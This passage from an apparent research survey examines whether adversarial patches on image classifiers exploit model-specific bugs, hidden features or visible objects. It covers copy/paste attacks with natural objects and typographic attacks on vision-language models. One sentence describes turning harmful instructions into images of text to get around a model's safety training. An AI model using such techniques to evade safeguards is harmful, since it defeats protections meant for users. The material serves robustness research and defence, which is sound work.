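The bee patch may work through its colourful balls, through a hidden pattern that predicts flies, or through an accident in the weights of one particular ResNet50, since chance affects the weights a network ends up with. An adversarial example that works in the third way is an adversarial bug. Crawford and colleagues describe such bugs as "irregular blind spots of a particular model instance".

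Checking for a bug first makes sense because it requires no theory about what the patch contains. Networks with the same architecture, training photographs and settings will still differ if they start from different random weights. An experimenter can train several such networks, insert the patch at the same positions in the same bee photographs, and compare the success rates. The success rate is the share of images that a network classifies as "fly" with the patch, minus the share it classifies as "fly" without it.

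Suppose the patch has an 80% success rate on the original network. If it reaches 60% to 75% on four copies, an accident of the original weights can't be the main cause. If it stays near zero on all four, the patch probably depends on something networks don't reliably learn from these photographs.

### Attacks that do not transfer

An adversarial example transfers if it also fools networks that the attacker did not use to make it. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to non-robust features, arguing that networks trained on similar data learn similar faint patterns, so an attack that reverses one of those patterns misleads them all. To test this, the researchers trained five architectures on the fixed-label images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also, when trained normally, fooled most often by the original network's adversarial examples.

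Nakkiran set out to build adversarial examples that would not transfer. He suspected that an ordinary attack adds real features of the target class along the way. For example, changing a dog into a plane might make the image bluer, because planes usually appear against a blue sky. To keep such features out, he trained ten extra ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 from new random starts, and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

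$$L(f, x', t) + \mathrm{mean}_i \; L(f_i, x', y)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $f$ the network under attack, $f_i$ the extra networks, $t$ the target class and $y$ the correct class. The first term is small when $f$ predicts $t$, and the second is small when the extra networks predict $y$. A change that pushes every network towards $t$ lowers the first term but raises the second.

Nakkiran then tested the images on another new ResNet18 that was not used in the search. He also repeated the fixed-label experiment by training a new network on these images.

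| Attack | Success on the attacked network | Success on a new network | Retrained network: matches correct class | Retrained network: matches next class in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, limit on each colour value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, limit on total size | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, same limit | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

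Changes to the images were limited to 8/255 for each colour value and 2.5 in total size. Nakkiran's images fooled the original network almost as often as ordinary adversarial examples did, but they almost never fooled a new network. A network trained on them mostly learned to match the visible content with the wrong label, so it often predicted the next class in the list.

The second term complicates this result because it rewards any change that makes the extra networks more confident in the correct class. The search may therefore add faint features of that class as well as leave out features of the target class. A network trained on the images would then learn the added features under the wrong label, and could score below chance even if some features of the target class remained.

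A replication by Crawford and colleagues largely answers this objection because it includes a version with random labels, where features of the correct class aren't consistently connected to the label. In that version, the retrained network scored 11.3%, about chance, compared with 62.0% when the images came from an ordinary attack. With fixed labels, it scored 7.8%, compared with 33.4% for the ordinary attack.

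Engstrom and colleagues accepted that Nakkiran had made adversarial examples that were bugs. They argued that his result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, since a new network trained on images that do not transfer also learns nothing useful from them. When they added his images to their plot of the five architectures, the new point fell on the same trend line.

Nakkiran also showed that a network can become vulnerable even when the data contain no faint predictive patterns. He generated all-black and all-white images with a little random noise in each pixel, then mislabeled 10% of them. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. But when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to reverse its answer on almost every test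 image.

The wrong labels explain the difference, because to match them the network has to give one answer for most black images and the opposite answer for a few nearly identical ones, so its output must change over very short distances. When Nakkiran stopped training after a single pass through the images, the network was still robust.

### A measure based on four retrained networks

Counting successful transfers misses partial effects. If an attack lowers the other networks' confidence in the correct class from 98% to 55%, their answer stays the same and the attack counts as a complete failure. Crawford and colleagues therefore compare the full list of confidences before and after the attack.

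For each network they attack, they train four others with the same architecture and procedure but different random starts, and average their outputs:

$$\tilde f(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} f_i(x), \qquad N = 4$$

They then measure how far this average moves between the original image $x_{src}$ and the adversarial image $x_{adv}$, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. In its usual form, the distance between two lists of confidences $p$ and $q$ is

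$$JS(p \,\|\, q) = \sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac12 \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{m_k}}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k + q_k}{2}$$

where $k$ runs over the classes. The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they give no confidence to any of the same classes. Because confident networks produce larger distances than hesitant ones, Crawford and colleagues divide by a reference value:

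$$JS_\Delta = \frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x_{src}) \,\|\, \tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}}$$

The reference $\rho_{y_{src},\,y_{adv}}$ is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered images, one from the source class $y_{src}$ and one from the class $y_{adv}$ that the attack produces. A score near 1 means the attack changed the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the other class would. A score near 0 means their outputs hardly changed, which suggests a bug.

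Suppose an attack makes one network classify a cat as a deer, and unaltered cats and deer are 0.75 apart on average. Before the attack, the four other networks give "cat" 98% and "deer" 2%. If the attack changes these figures to 95.5% and 4.5%, the distance is about 0.06 and the score is $0.06 / 0.75 = 0.08$. If it changes them to 37% and 63%, the distance is about 0.60 and the score is $0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80$.

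Crawford and colleagues report the shares of attacks that score below 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Even 0.10 is a strict limit. In this example, an attack that lowered the confidence in "cat" to 70% would score about 0.47, although the four networks would still answer "cat". The share below 0.10 therefore leaves out many attacks that lower other networks' confidence without changing their answers.

The score also doesn't measure which class the prediction changes to. An attack aimed at "deer" could score close to 1 by making the other networks classify the image as "dog". An experimenter testing a patch meant to produce one particular class also needs the success rate on the copies.

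### Flipping, cropping and rotating the image

The CIFAR-10 networks were trained on randomly altered versions of each photograph, with flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and changes of colour. This makes a network more likely to rely on patterns that survive such alterations. If an attack uses those patterns, it should usually survive the alterations too.

Crawford and colleagues checked this with two sets of adversarial images, one from an ordinary targeted attack and one from Nakkiran's method, which builds images that don't transfer. Both changed each colour value by up to 16/255. After the random alterations, 95.1% of the ordinary adversarial images still produced the target class and 4.5% went back to the correct one. Of the images made with Nakkiran's method, only 3.9% still produced the target class and 85.7% went back to the correct one.

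This preliminary check takes little compute because it needs only the original network. But the experiment compared two extremes, and Crawford and colleagues say that bugs and attacks through features of the data probably lie "on a continuous spectrum". Even Nakkiran's method may leave some non-robust features in the images. The check also requires a network trained with random alterations, and the result depends heavily on how strong those alterations were.

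An effect that disappears after a small alteration may still come from the data rather than from a fault in one network. Zhang and colleagues reported hidden cues in unaltered photographs that can mislead a network, and painting over a 2% border sometimes stops them from misleading it. If those cues are non-robust features, then patterns learned from the data can be as fragile as a fault in one network.

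### How attack strength and training change the mix

The share of bugs among successful attacks falls sharply as the attacker makes larger changes. Crawford and colleagues measured this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. A dash marks an attack strength they did not report for that network.

| Largest change to a colour value | CIFAR-10, normal training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, normal training | SVHN, adversarial training |
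|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – | – | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – | 34.7% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% | 1.2% | 7.0% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% | – | 1.3% |

Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller changes than non-robust features do, but that gradient-based attacks tend to use the features once the allowed change is large enough. They think this happens because predictive features influence the loss most during training, and the attacks follow the gradient of that loss.

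On CIFAR-10, adversarial training seems to increase the share of successful attacks that are bugs, but far fewer attacks succeed. Under the 5/255 attack, the adversarially trained network still classified 78.8% of the test photographs correctly, compared with 0.7% for the normally trained one. Attacks that score below 0.10 therefore succeeded on at most about 9% of all photographs after adversarial training, and on about 14% after normal training. On SVHN, the corresponding figures are about 3% and 18%, which is better evidence for the researchers' view that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as the reversal of non-robust features.

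These percentages measure what one kind of attack tends to find, not how many bugs a network has. At 8/255, only 0.2% of successful ordinary attacks on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network scored below 0.10. Yet at the same strength, Nakkiran succeeded on 98.6% of his images with attacks that almost never transferred. The two experiments used different ResNets, but the gap is so large that the search method must explain most of it.

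Another result from Crawford and colleagues suggests that bugs and non-robust features are separate weaknesses. They used sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to find weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. It removed many of the bugs, cutting the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5% under the 1/255 attack on CIFAR-10. But it left features of the data as fragile as before. The average change needed to manipulate them stayed at 0.013 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

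Crawford and colleagues measured only faint changes spread across the whole image, so applying the trend in the table to patches is an extrapolation. If the trend also holds for the much larger changes in a patch, patches made by ordinary gradient steps should rarely be pure bugs.

### Choosing the networks to compare

The copies should have the same architecture as the original, because attacks often fail on other architectures even when they use features of the data. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used a ResNet50 to make targeted adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet photographs. These succeeded 77.9% of the time on DenseNet121, another convolutional network, but only 15.3% on a revised version of ResNet50, 3.9% on the transformer ViT, and 0.4% on CLIP.

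The researchers then made the attacks with what they call a slightly robust ResNet50, which had been adversarially trained with only very small perturbations. Success rose to 64.5% on the revised ResNet50, 33.4% on ViT and 11.2% on CLIP. Springer and colleagues' explanation is that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every network they tested, whereas two ordinary networks may have much less in common. An attack that fails on ViT may therefore use a real pattern in the photographs that ViT has not learned or uses differently.

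How well an attack works on other networks also depends on how the attacker searches for it. With a more common loss function, the attacks from the ordinary ResNet50 succeeded on DenseNet121 only 40.5% of the time, instead of 77.9%. A weak result on other networks can therefore come from a poor search as well as from a bug.

Even networks with the same architecture can differ greatly, and Crawford and colleagues warn that their measure may fail where performance varies widely between training runs. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined this variation using certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a given size alters a network's answer. The correlation between results on two test sets was at least 96.6% for networks trained on handwritten digits, but fell as low as 31.1% for networks trained on a dataset called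 Mars Frost. A copy that resists a patch on one set of photographs may therefore be no more resistant than the others on the next set, so using several copies and more than one set is safer.

Retrained copies also share their training photographs, including any with wrong labels. Nakkiran's black and white images show that fitting wrong labels can create vulnerabilities, so copies that fit the same wrong labels might share some vulnerabilities. Training some copies on a different sample of photographs would reduce this risk. Ilyas and colleagues note that adversarial examples often transfer even between networks trained on independent samples.

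### Visible features and hidden patterns both transfer

If the bee patch also fools the retrained copies, its effect does not come from a fault in one network. The cause could still be either the balls or a hidden pattern, because perturbations that people would hardly notice can also transfer. On CIFAR-10, such perturbations from ordinary attacks transferred to a new network in 52.1% or 82.5% of cases, depending on the kind of limit placed on them.

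Objects that anyone can recognise can mislead many networks too. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected web photographs that show a bird feeder but no hummingbird, and four ImageNet networks classified them as "hummingbird". Some of these photographs showed bees on the feeder, and "bee" is also an ImageNet class. About 15% of the hummingbird photographs in the training data show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one, so different networks could all learn the association.

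A failure to transfer doesn't rule out a visible cause, either. Neuhaus and colleagues note that not every network picks up every misleading association in the data. The black and white birds could be the real cause of the error in Casper and colleagues' classifier and still not mislead a network that represents images differently.

Flipping, cropping and rotating the image is even less informative for patches. *Adversarial patch* optimised its patches under random changes, and Casper and colleagues did the same. Casper and colleagues used rotation, changes of perspective, blur, noise and colour changes, and trained their pixel-level patches under the same conditions. This favours patches that survive all these changes, so a patch will usually pass the check whether it works through a visible object, a hidden texture or a fault in one network.

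Some patches work on networks they weren't trained against. Casper and colleagues trained patches against seven networks together, then tested them on a ResNet50 outside that group. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction gave the target class a mean confidence above 0.1. The sticker from *Adversarial patch* also had some effect on a commercial image-recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture.

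A patch trained on several networks at once has to exploit something they have in common, so these results show that shared features can be enough to make a patch work. But Casper and colleagues made the bee patch using only one ResNet50. To find out whether it depends on an accident in that network's weights, someone would have to test it on other ResNet50s trained from different random starting weights.

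## Testing the explanation with natural objects

Retraining a network can show whether the bee patch works through something in the training photographs, but not whether that something is the colourful balls or a hidden pattern. To find out whether the balls matter, an experimenter can paste photographs of similar objects into pictures of bees and check whether the network labels them "fly". Nobody has adjusted these photographs to fool the network, so they can't contain a pattern that an optimiser added.

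Casper and colleagues used natural objects to test interpretations of their own adversarial patches. They pointed out that anyone can come up with an interpretation, such as "bee features plus colourful balls suggest a fly", but that it is hard to show that it is right. They judged an interpretation by whether it helped them fool the network again, this time with natural objects. In a copy/paste attack, pasting one natural image into another makes the network give an unexpected class.

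### How feature-level adversaries are made

The interpretation comes from a feature-level adversary, an adversarial example made by changing the internal values of an image generator. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, which turns random numbers and a class name into an image resembling a photograph. They kept the generator's weights fixed and added a perturbation $\delta$ to the values in one of its inner layers. The later layers turned the altered values into a picture. Because those layers have learned to produce parts of photographs, changing $\delta$ tends to alter an object, a colour or a texture across many pixels.

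The attack searches for the $\delta$ that gives the lowest value of

$$\mathrm{mean}_{\,x,\,t,\,l}\Big[-\log C_{\hat y}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big) + L_{reg}\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $A$ runs the generator, applies a random transformation $t$ to its output, and inserts the result into a source image $x$ at location $l$. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for the target class $\hat y$. This loss is about 4.6 when the network gives "fly" a confidence of 0.01, and about 0.03 when the confidence is 0.97. It is the negative of the quantity that Brown and colleagues maximised to make the toaster patch.

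In the basic version of the attack, the second term is total variation, a smoothness penalty that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It discourages fine-grained patterns but does not rule out a hidden motif, because gentle shading adds little to the penalty and a fine texture can remain if it lowers the first term by more than it raises the second.

Casper and colleagues also made disguised patches, which should look like something other than the target class. For these they used

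$$L_{reg}(a) = \lambda_1 TV(a) + \lambda_2 L_{logistic}[D(P(a))] + \lambda_3 H[C'(P(a))] - \lambda_4 L_{x\text{-}ent}[C'(P(a)), \hat y]$$

where $P(a)$ is the patch on its own, resized, and the $\lambda$s set the weight of each term. $TV$ is the smoothness penalty. $D$ is a discriminator, a network that learned to tell generated images from real ones, and its term is low when the patch passes for real. $C'$ is a second classifier. $H$ is the entropy of its output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when the classifier gives nearly all its confidence to one class. The last term falls as the second classifier becomes less confident that the patch shows the target class. Together, the terms favour a realistic picture of some definite thing that is not a fly, and the training process settles what that thing is.

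The disguise depends on two networks' outputs for the patch, so it only approximates what a person would see. The copy/paste experiments did not use the disguise terms, so those patches could show parts of the target class. An experimenter looking for a surprising cause has to notice such parts and set them aside.

The researchers made three types of attack. The first used square patches that covered a sixteenth of the image. The second replaced a block of the generator's internal values to change one region of a generated picture. The third cut out such a region, whatever its shape, and pasted it into another image. The second and third types could cover an eighth of the image.

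Casper and colleagues then compared seven versions of the patch attack, with 250 patches for each. The patches made by adjusting pixels directly fooled the network least. This result leaves open whether the patches work through what people can see in them. Direct control of the pixels should have helped if fine hidden texture gave an attacker a large advantage, but all seven versions included the smoothness penalty, which limits fine texture. A generator may also make good patches easier to find.

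### From a description to a prediction

To design a copy/paste attack, Casper and colleagues chose a source class and a target class and made several adversaries that worked across the source class. They looked through these for a motif that resembled a natural object, then pasted photographs of that object into images of the source class.

The description must be specific enough that an experiment could show it is wrong. "The network associates colourful balls with flies" could fit almost any result, because it doesn't specify which images should show the association or how strong it should be. A better version would be "When this ResNet50 correctly classifies a photograph as a bee, pasting in a picture of round, brightly coloured objects will make it output 'fly' more often than pasting in an unrelated object of the same size." An experimenter can also decide in advance how large the difference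 must be to support the explanation.

The wording of the explanation determines which photographs can test it. If round, coloured shapes fool the network, then photographs of berries, balloons and snooker balls should have the same effect as the adversarial example. If only the colours matter, a pile of toy bricks should also work, and if only the roundness matters, so should grey pebbles. Testing these alternatives can show that the first explanation was too broad or too narrow, even if it was partly right.

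The source class belongs in the prediction because the feature may have an effect only on images of that class. Casper and colleagues checked this by making pictures with no bee in them that activated the network's "fly" output as strongly as possible. These pictures showed only limited signs of anything like a traffic light, so someone who studied the "fly" class alone would probably not have thought of trying a traffic light.

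### The traffic light, the elephant and the failed reversal

For the bee, Casper and colleagues chose a traffic light, whose round coloured lamps resemble the balls in the patch. When they pasted one into a photograph that the network had classified as "bee" with 55% confidence, the network classified the new image as "fly" with 97% confidence.

An ordinary photograph of a traffic light was enough to make this network mistake a bee for a fly, so the error doesn't require a pattern built by an optimiser. The result also fits the description the researchers had taken from the patch, but since a traffic light isn't a ball, it supports the broader description "round, coloured shapes".

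However, the network's answer was not hard to change, because its confidence in "bee" was only 55% before the pasting. A different object might also have changed the answer, by covering part of the bee or distracting from it. The published figures only compare the confidence before and after pasting, so they cannot separate the effect of a traffic light from the effect of pasting in any object.

In another case, adversaries that made the network classify Indian elephants as African elephants contained blue colouring. Pasting a blue object into a picture of an Indian elephant had the same effect. This prediction is more surprising than the one about bees, since blue has no obvious connection with either animal. The pictures that most strongly activated "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant", so the researchers found the association only by starting from elephant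 photographs.

They also tried to make the network classify traffic lights as flies, this time by pasting bees into the pictures, but did not claim that the examples were necessarily adversarial. A bee looks a lot like a fly, so the answer "fly" would not have been very surprising. In a later paper, Casper and colleagues wrote that the examples had failed to produce the target class.

Both experiments put a bee and a traffic light in the same picture, but only the one with the bee as the main subject produced the label "fly". The rule "bee plus traffic light gives fly" is too simple. The result may depend on which object is larger, or on how much detail the bee keeps when it is shrunk to fit a patch. A good prediction has to state which object is the main subject and which is inserted.

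### What to compare the pasted object with

The simplest comparison is with the same photograph before anything is pasted in. The success rate already includes this comparison. Suppose an experimenter uses 50 photographs of bees, and the network classifies one of them as a fly with nothing pasted in and 21 as flies with a traffic light pasted in. The success rate is $42\% - 2\% = 40\%$.

Pasting an unrelated object of the same size in the same place shows how much of the traffic light's effect comes from covering up the bee or adding clutter. If a teapot makes the network answer "fly" for two of the 50 photographs, its success rate is 4%, and the traffic light itself accounts for a further 36 points. The teapot should resemble the traffic light in brightness and contrast, because a dull grey object would be too weak a comparison. Several unrelated objects are better than one, because any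 single object might happen to have its own connection with flies.

Pasting a photograph of the target class into an image checks whether an ordinary picture of that class is enough to produce the effect. *Adversarial Patch* used a real toaster for this check. Casper and colleagues used whole photographs, which gave the mean confidence of 0.0024 mentioned earlier, and pieces cut from the middle of photographs, which gave 0.0018.

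Those averages cover randomly chosen target classes and source images, so they are a poor guide to the effect of placing a picture of a fly beside a bee. When the source and target classes are similar, the target's own features can be effective. In their later paper, Casper and colleagues searched automatically for natural patches that would make a network mistake images of one class for a class it commonly confuses with them. Of the patches they found, 6.9% succeeded at least 50% of the time. After the same amount of screening, 10.4% of pieces cut from photographs of the target class reached that success rate.

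Natural patches are still useful because they can reveal a cause that nobody would have guessed, whereas a picture of a fly that makes a network answer "fly" reveals very little. But given these figures, an experimenter working with similar classes must check that the pasted object doesn't resemble the target. If the network responded to the traffic light's lamps as it does to a fly's compound eyes, the visible cause of the error would be that resemblance rather than "colourful balls".

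The last safeguard is to test on held-out source images, meaning bee photographs not used to make the adversarial patch or choose the traffic light. With 50 such photographs, an observed share of 40% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points in either direction, since $1.96\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6 / 50} \approx 0.14$. That is precise enough to distinguish a traffic light at 40% from a teapot at 4%, but not to tell whether berries at 45% work better than balloons at 35%.

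### Ten photographs tried and six images shown

Casper and colleagues tried at most ten natural patches for each copy/paste attack, except in the failed attempt to turn traffic lights into flies. Stating this limit was good practice because a single success is weaker evidence when an experimenter has tried more photographs.

Suppose a photograph of colourful balls has a 40% chance of fooling the network if the description is right, and a 5% chance, the same as any unrelated object, if the description is wrong. If an experimenter picks one such photograph in advance and it fools the network, that result is $0.40/0.05 = 8$ times as likely if the description is right as if it is wrong.

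Now suppose the experimenter tries ten photographs and reports only that at least one worked. If each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of this is $1 - 0.6^{10} = 0.99$ under the right description and $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$ under the wrong one. The result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the right description, so it is much weaker evidence. If the experimenter instead reports all ten outcomes, and four of them are successes, the ratio is

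$$\left(\frac{0.40}{0.05}\right)^4 \left(\frac{0.60}{0.95}\right)^6 \approx 260$$

Trying ten photographs is therefore a strength if the experimenter reports every result, and a weakness if only the best one appears.

The researchers also made a second selection when they chose which images to publish. For each attack, they displayed the six images, out of 50 from the source class, in which the pasted object raised the target confidence most. The mean confidences printed beside them, before and after pasting, cover only those six. The examples therefore show that the effect exists but not how common it is, because they could look just as convincing if the object had no effect on the other 44 images.

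It is especially easy to find a natural patch that fools the classifier on a single image. Casper and colleagues ran an automated search over 5,000 pairs of similar classes, and for all but one pair, at least one natural patch fooled the classifier on at least one source image. They also found that screening more photographs raised the success rate of the ones selected, as expected when an experimenter keeps the best of a larger group.

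An experimenter can correct for both kinds of selection by splitting the images into two halves. They use the first half to choose the photographs of balls and adjust their size, then measure the success rate on the second half, counting every image and making no further choices. To make a claim about colourful balls in general, they also need new photographs of balls for the second half, because the first ones may have succeeded through some peculiarity of those photographs.

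### Earlier copy/paste attacks

The idea of testing an interpretation by pasting in a natural object predates the bee patch. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the features that the ImageNet classifier InceptionV1 responds to. They collected the network's internal activations from a million images, grouped similar activations, and generated a picture to represent each group. They could then compare two classes and see which features favoured one over the other.

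In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one feature on the shark side seemed to respond to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth and also to the red stitching on a baseball. The researchers predicted that a baseball would make the network more likely to classify a whale as a shark. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's top answer became "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer changed to "baseball".

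How the network's answer changes with the baseball's size helps test the explanation. A small baseball adds some red stitching to a picture still dominated by the whale, while a large one provides enough evidence for the class "baseball". An experimenter can try the same thing with the bee. If a traffic light works by adding coloured lights to an insect, a range of sizes should give "fly", and larger ones should give "traffic light".

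Carter and colleagues also found that the network seemed to use a feature connected with steam locomotives to recognise scuba divers' air tanks. Pasting a picture of a steam locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeller moved the classification towards "scuba diver". Adding noodles to a frying pan moved the classification towards "wok", though less strongly, and the researchers suspect that the training data had more photographs of noodles in woks than in frying pans. If so, the noodle error comes from biased data, while the baseball error comes from the way the network represents images.

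This group tested ten patches on 1,000 training images each, and the network's answer changed to the target class in about two out of five cases. The rate rose to about one in two when they chose the most effective size and the best of the four corners for each image, another example of selection raising a success rate. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise to check that it wasn't just covering evidence for the original class. Noise is a useful control for that, but it contains no object, so it can't show whether any other recognisable object would have had the same effect.

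Carter and colleagues acknowledge that optimised adversarial patches work far more reliably than theirs. As with the toaster patch and the real toaster, the difference could come from hidden patterns or from an exaggerated visible feature.

The name "copy-paste" comes from *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020). Mu and Andreas started from individual neurons in a ResNet18 that classifies scenes, and searched for the logical formula that best matched where each neuron became active. One neuron, for example, responded to water or rivers that were not blue. To make a prediction from the formula, the experimenter also needs to know how strongly the neuron's connections favour each class.

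The neuron that responds to water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas turned the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto", as it did in many of the other networks they tried. This is one of the cleaner tests in this literature because the edit changes one property that people can see and name, and leaves the shapes in the scene alone. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer to "clean room", but this did not hold across networks, so the researchers think the association is specific to one model.

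Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted images. Very small images had no effect on the answer. With larger ones, the igloo attack worked quite reliably, while an attack that changed "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable. They warn against treating descriptions of neurons as "causal proof" that a model encodes a concept, since the descriptions are based on correlations with neuron activity. The pasting experiment provides stronger evidence than a description alone because it shows how changing the image affects the answer.

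The third precedent is the weakest. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) built a system that writes a short description of what a neuron responds to. They looked for descriptions that mention dissimilar things and found a neuron that responds to both animals and vehicles. When they pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian", which they present as an animal class with no connection to the vehicle.

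The experimenters chose only three photographs, and the "amphibian" example is weaker than it seems because in ImageNet the label means amphibious vehicles. Frogs and salamanders have their own classes. A network that labels a picture containing a half-track "amphibian" has confused two kinds of military vehicle. This is why an experimenter should look at photographs from the target class before calling a result unexpected.

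### Written words that mislead

A written word is the clearest case of a visible cause. Vision-language models can misidentify an object because someone put the name of another object next to it. Hernandez and colleagues cite the best-known example, which Goh and colleagues reported in 2021, in which the model classifies an apple as an iPod when the word "iPod" is written on it.

*SCAM*, a dataset by Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), provides a good control for this effect. Nine people photographed everyday objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The dataset has 1,162 images, with 660 kinds of object and 206 words or phrases. The researchers also made a copy of each image with the writing painted over in the colour of the note. The object, the background and the note are the same in both versions, so any difference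 in the model's answer comes from the writing.

Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. The 99 models that match images with text lost an average of 26 percentage points of accuracy when the writing was visible. Models that answer questions in text varied widely.

| Model | Accuracy with the word painted over | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
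| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The result for CLIP is the most useful for identifying the cause. If the writing had only made the model choose at random between the two answers, its accuracy would have been about 50%. Its accuracy was 33.9%, so it chose the written word much more often than chance would explain, which means the writing shifted its answers towards the word's meaning.

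Westerhoff and colleagues then replaced the handwriting with the same words in a computer typeface, which changed the pen strokes, pressure and shading. Among the matching models that did well on the painted-over images, the handwritten word fooled the average model on 359 images, and the typed word fooled it on 341 of those, or 95%. For a hidden pattern to explain this, it would have to appear in nine people's handwriting and in a digital font, and point to a different class for each word. Such a pattern would be hard to distinguish from the shapes of the letters, which people can see.

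Pictures with larger notes also produced more errors. This fits the same explanation, although the notes differ between photographs in other ways. The test still lacks a control in which the note carries a nonsense word, or a real word that matches neither answer. That control would show how much of the effect comes from writing of any kind.

A smaller experiment also shows fairly clearly how a model learns this weakness. Hernandez and colleagues trained a new ResNet18 on ten ImageNet classes and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. When they tested it on photographs with randomly chosen names in the corner, it was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text. The printed names had been reliable during training, so the network learned to use them.

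Larger models resist misleading words better, but these words can still fool them. *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) tested multimodal models on questions about videos with sound. Misleading text in the picture fooled a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 49.82% of cases and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 56.72%. On these questions, it worked better against both models than misleading speech or a misleading text prompt.

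Attackers also use methods other than sticky notes. *QuISE* (2026) describes some that choose a word and its location together so that the text looks natural in the scene, and others that turn harmful instructions into pictures of text to get around a model's safety training. Its defence edits out image content that is irrelevant to the question. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) instead changes the parts of CLIP's image network that carry most of the information about written words, which made the model more resistant to typographic attacks without retraining.

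### What a photograph brings with it

The bee is harder to test than the written word because it is hard to replace a traffic light's texture while keeping everything that makes it look like a traffic light. A photograph of one contains three round lamps, but also the fine ridges of the lenses, a particular kind of glare and a characteristic boundary between the dark case and the sky. Pasting in the photograph adds all of these details, including any that people don't notice.

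A hidden pattern typical of traffic lights could therefore change the label from "bee" to "fly". The copy/paste attack would then succeed even if the description "colourful balls" were wrong. Using ten different photographs of traffic lights doesn't solve this, because all ten are likely to share the pattern.

This is less of a problem with sentences, because a typed word has no grain or shading that could be the real cause of a mistake. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, and found a neuron that linked the word "nobody" with contradiction. When they changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the network wrongly answered that this contradicted a sentence about three women preparing a meal. The added word's connection with other words might matter, but an experimenter can be sure of what was added.

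When the test uses images, the best safeguard against a shared hidden detail is to vary the objects. Berries, balloons, snooker balls and traffic lights come from different settings and have different surfaces, so they probably share fewer hidden details than ten traffic lights do. Drawings and plain coloured discs would share even fewer. If all of these make the network answer "fly", and grey discs of the same size do not, a hidden texture is a much less likely explanation. If only the traffic lights have this effect, the cause is something about traffic lights, visible or hidden, and the balls in the patch may have pointed to them only by luck.

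The traffic light and the original patch both make the network answer "fly", but they might do so in different ways. The best argument that they share a cause is that the patch led the researchers to try a traffic light. This argument is weaker if unrelated objects often make the network answer "fly" too. If one in twenty does, the traffic light would be unlikely to succeed by coincidence, but if one in three does, a coincidence wouldn't be surprising.

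A failed test is also ambiguous. The balls in the patch may be brighter, more numerous or better arranged than those in the photographs, so an ordinary photograph of balls might not fool the network even if the visible balls in the patch do. An experimenter can reduce this doubt by trying several sizes and positions, as Mu and Andreas did, and by choosing photographs that match the patch's colours. But to separate the visible object from the fine patterns that come with it, the experimenter has to remove one from the image and keep the other.

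## Searching for natural objects automatically

In a manual copy/paste test, a person has to look at an adversarial patch and think of a natural object to try, such as a traffic light to paste beside a bee. This limits the test to the few objects that come to mind. Casper and colleagues replaced this step with an automatic search called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). It starts from synthetic patches that fool the network and searches a large collection of photographs for ones that produce similar activations in the network. A person only has to interpret the photographs it finds.

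### From thirty synthetic patches to ten photographs

Casper and colleagues attacked ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. For each pair of source and target classes, they made 30 synthetic patches with the image generator BigGAN and kept the 10 that fooled the network best. While making the patches, they penalised any in which a second classifier recognised the target class.

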